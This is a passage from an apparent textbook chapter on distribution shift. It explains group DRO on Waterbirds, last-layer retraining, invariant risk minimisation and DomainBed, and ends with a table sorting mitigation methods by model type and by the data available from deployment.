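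Developers can reduce the risk by skipping inputs with very uncertain predictions or by regularly restoring the original weights. They can also reward variety across the batch by adding a term that favours a high entropy of the average prediction. For two cats and two dogs, correct and confident predictions average 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.69. A collapsed model confidently gives all four images the same label, so its average has an entropy of 0. The term can backfire under label shift, because it would push a model to label some images as dogs in a batch that contains only cats. A model can collapse without obvious signs, so it seems unwise to run test-time adaptation without checking some labelled cases.

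### Training for the worst group

A developer who has no data from deployment may still know which features could mislead the model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this situation in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds that mostly match the bird's habitat, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut for identifying the bird. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

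Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups, here the four combinations of bird and background, and looks for the model f that minimises

max over groups g of Err_g(f)

where Err_g(f) is the average loss in group g. The average loss on any mixture of groups is at most the loss in the worst group, so a low maximum protects against every possible mixture. During training, the method keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it by exp(η · loss) at each update, where η is a step size, before rescaling the weights to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step with η = 1 changes the weights to 27% and 73%.

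A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO faces the same difficulty as importance weighting. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with ways to prevent a perfect fit. The table gives the accuracy on new pictures from the worst group in Waterbirds:

| How they trained the network | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until it fitted every example | 60.0% | 76.9% |
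| With a strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| With early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| With the best settings from a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% |

With ordinary training, the network did much worse on the smallest groups when it was prevented from fitting the training data perfectly, because it then fit the large groups at the expense of the small ones. Part of the gain in the last row came from adding C / √n to the loss of each group, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is larger for small groups because a network overfits them more. With C = 2, it is 0.27 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498.

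A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight in inverse proportion to its size, regardless of how hard the group is. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, not far behind group DRO. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a shortcut for spotting contradictions, it scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training's 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5% when the groups were mixed as in training, so it is a poor choice if the mix will stay the same. It also requires a group label for every training example and only protects against new mixtures of those groups. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the species within the smallest Waterbirds group, most existing methods became notably less accurate on the worst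 group.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that much of this effort may be unnecessary. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. It correctly classified only 38.4% of the group it did worst on, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final decision.

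Their remedy keeps all the layers that compute features and trains a new last layer on a small set in which every group is equally common. This is just logistic regression on the network's features. Even with 1.2 million images it took minutes on one processor once the features had been stored. Only the small set needs group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of group DRO on four benchmarks:

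| Benchmark and shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, hair colour (gender) | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (negation) | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (mention of a social group) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The comparison slightly favours the new last layer, which trained on validation data that group DRO used only to choose settings.

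Two papers from 2026 report similar figures. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, group DRO scores 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments, all within about a point of the figures above. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, last-layer retraining scores slightly higher than group DRO on Waterbirds (92.3% against 91.6%) and leads by more on two other image collections, MetaShift (72.8% against 67.1%) and NICO++ (87.3% against 76.1%). Both papers use these methods as baselines for their own, so the researchers had little reason to tune them fully.

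Retraining the last layer seems to help mainly when the small set is better balanced than the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both sets from 0.05 to 1. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the small set was better balanced. Earlier work had found gains even when the small set was as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining was beneficial in itself. Hill and colleagues attribute those gains mainly to hidden improvements in balance. For example, the Waterbirds validation set is more balanced than the training set. A developer who cannot find more minority examples, or some substitute for group labels, is therefore unlikely to gain much from the method.

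The new last layer is also limited to the features that reach it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. Earlier layers may still hold them, and the paper reports significant gains from retraining on features from all layers. Retraining on all layers would not help with a medical image, for instance, if the network had never learned to represent the signs of disease.

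### What stays the same across environments

Group DRO requires the developer to name the shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation tries to find it by comparing several environments, such as hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It looks for features Φ on which one and the same classifier c is the best possible in every training environment e. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out, the problem is to minimise

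Σ Err_e(c ∘ Φ), where c achieves the lowest possible Err_e for every e

and c ∘ Φ is the model that computes the features and then classifies them.

Suppose a sign in the lungs agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of patients at each of two hospitals, while a mark left by the X-ray machine agrees for 95% at the first and 85% at the second. Ordinary training would favor the mark because it is more accurate at both. But the best classifier based on the mark would give a probability of 95% at the first hospital and 85% at the second, so no single classifier based on it is best for both. The best classifier based on the lung sign would give 80% at every hospital, so the lung sign passes the test. At a third hospital where the mark agrees for only 10% of patients, a model based on the mark would be wrong for 90% of them, while one based on the lung sign would still be right for 80%.

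If the mark had agreed for 90% of patients at both hospitals, it would have passed the test too, so the method depends on training environments that differ in the right respect. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) adds that solving the problem exactly is generally infeasible, because checking one candidate for Φ requires finding the best classifier for every environment. The main theoretical guarantee covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments.

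*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialised methods under equal conditions and found little benefit from them. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven datasets, each with several environments, and nine training methods. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the state of the art across all the datasets.

How well a mitigation method performs in an experiment depends heavily on how researchers choose its settings, such as the strength of a penalty. A developer without labels from deployment cannot tell which settings work best there. Researchers who choose those settings in an experiment are implicitly using labelled deployment data, which helps methods with more settings to adjust more than it helps others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and compare three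 such rules.

This is consistent with the results on Waterbirds, where the deployment data contain the same four groups in a different mixture and the developer has labels for these groups. In the harder problem that DomainBed addresses, the model has to work in an environment it has never seen, and the training data may not reveal which features will stay reliable. For that problem, better or broader training data seem a safer choice than a special loss function, as the experiments with CLIP also suggest.

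### Methods for each kind of model

Many of these methods assume a fixed list of classes, so they need some adjustment for text generators and agents. For large generative models, Yang and colleagues list retrieval, worked examples in the prompt, further training during use and direct edits to stored facts. The table adds the remedies from the eight cases and sorts all the methods by what information the developer has from deployment.

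| Available from deployment | Classifiers | Forecasting models | Text and image generators | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | Fine-tuning, with averaged weights; local retraining, as for the sepsis alarm | Weekly refitting, as in ARGO; adaptive conformal intervals | Retrieval of current documents; fine-tuning on users' prompts with good answers | DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the agent gets into |
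| Inputs only | Importance weighting; corrected class frequencies; test-time adaptation | Removing each series' level and scale; importance weighting | On-policy distillation on users' prompts; tests built from real conversations | Tests that replay past sessions with simulated tools |
| Nothing | Broad pretraining; group DRO or a new last layer, if the developer knows the shortcut | Similar extremes from other regions; a loss that preserves unlikely outcomes | Varied training data; training to say "I don't know"; noise added to an image generator's training inputs | Varied training levels, as with CoinRun's coin; safety training that explains reasons; limits on permissions |
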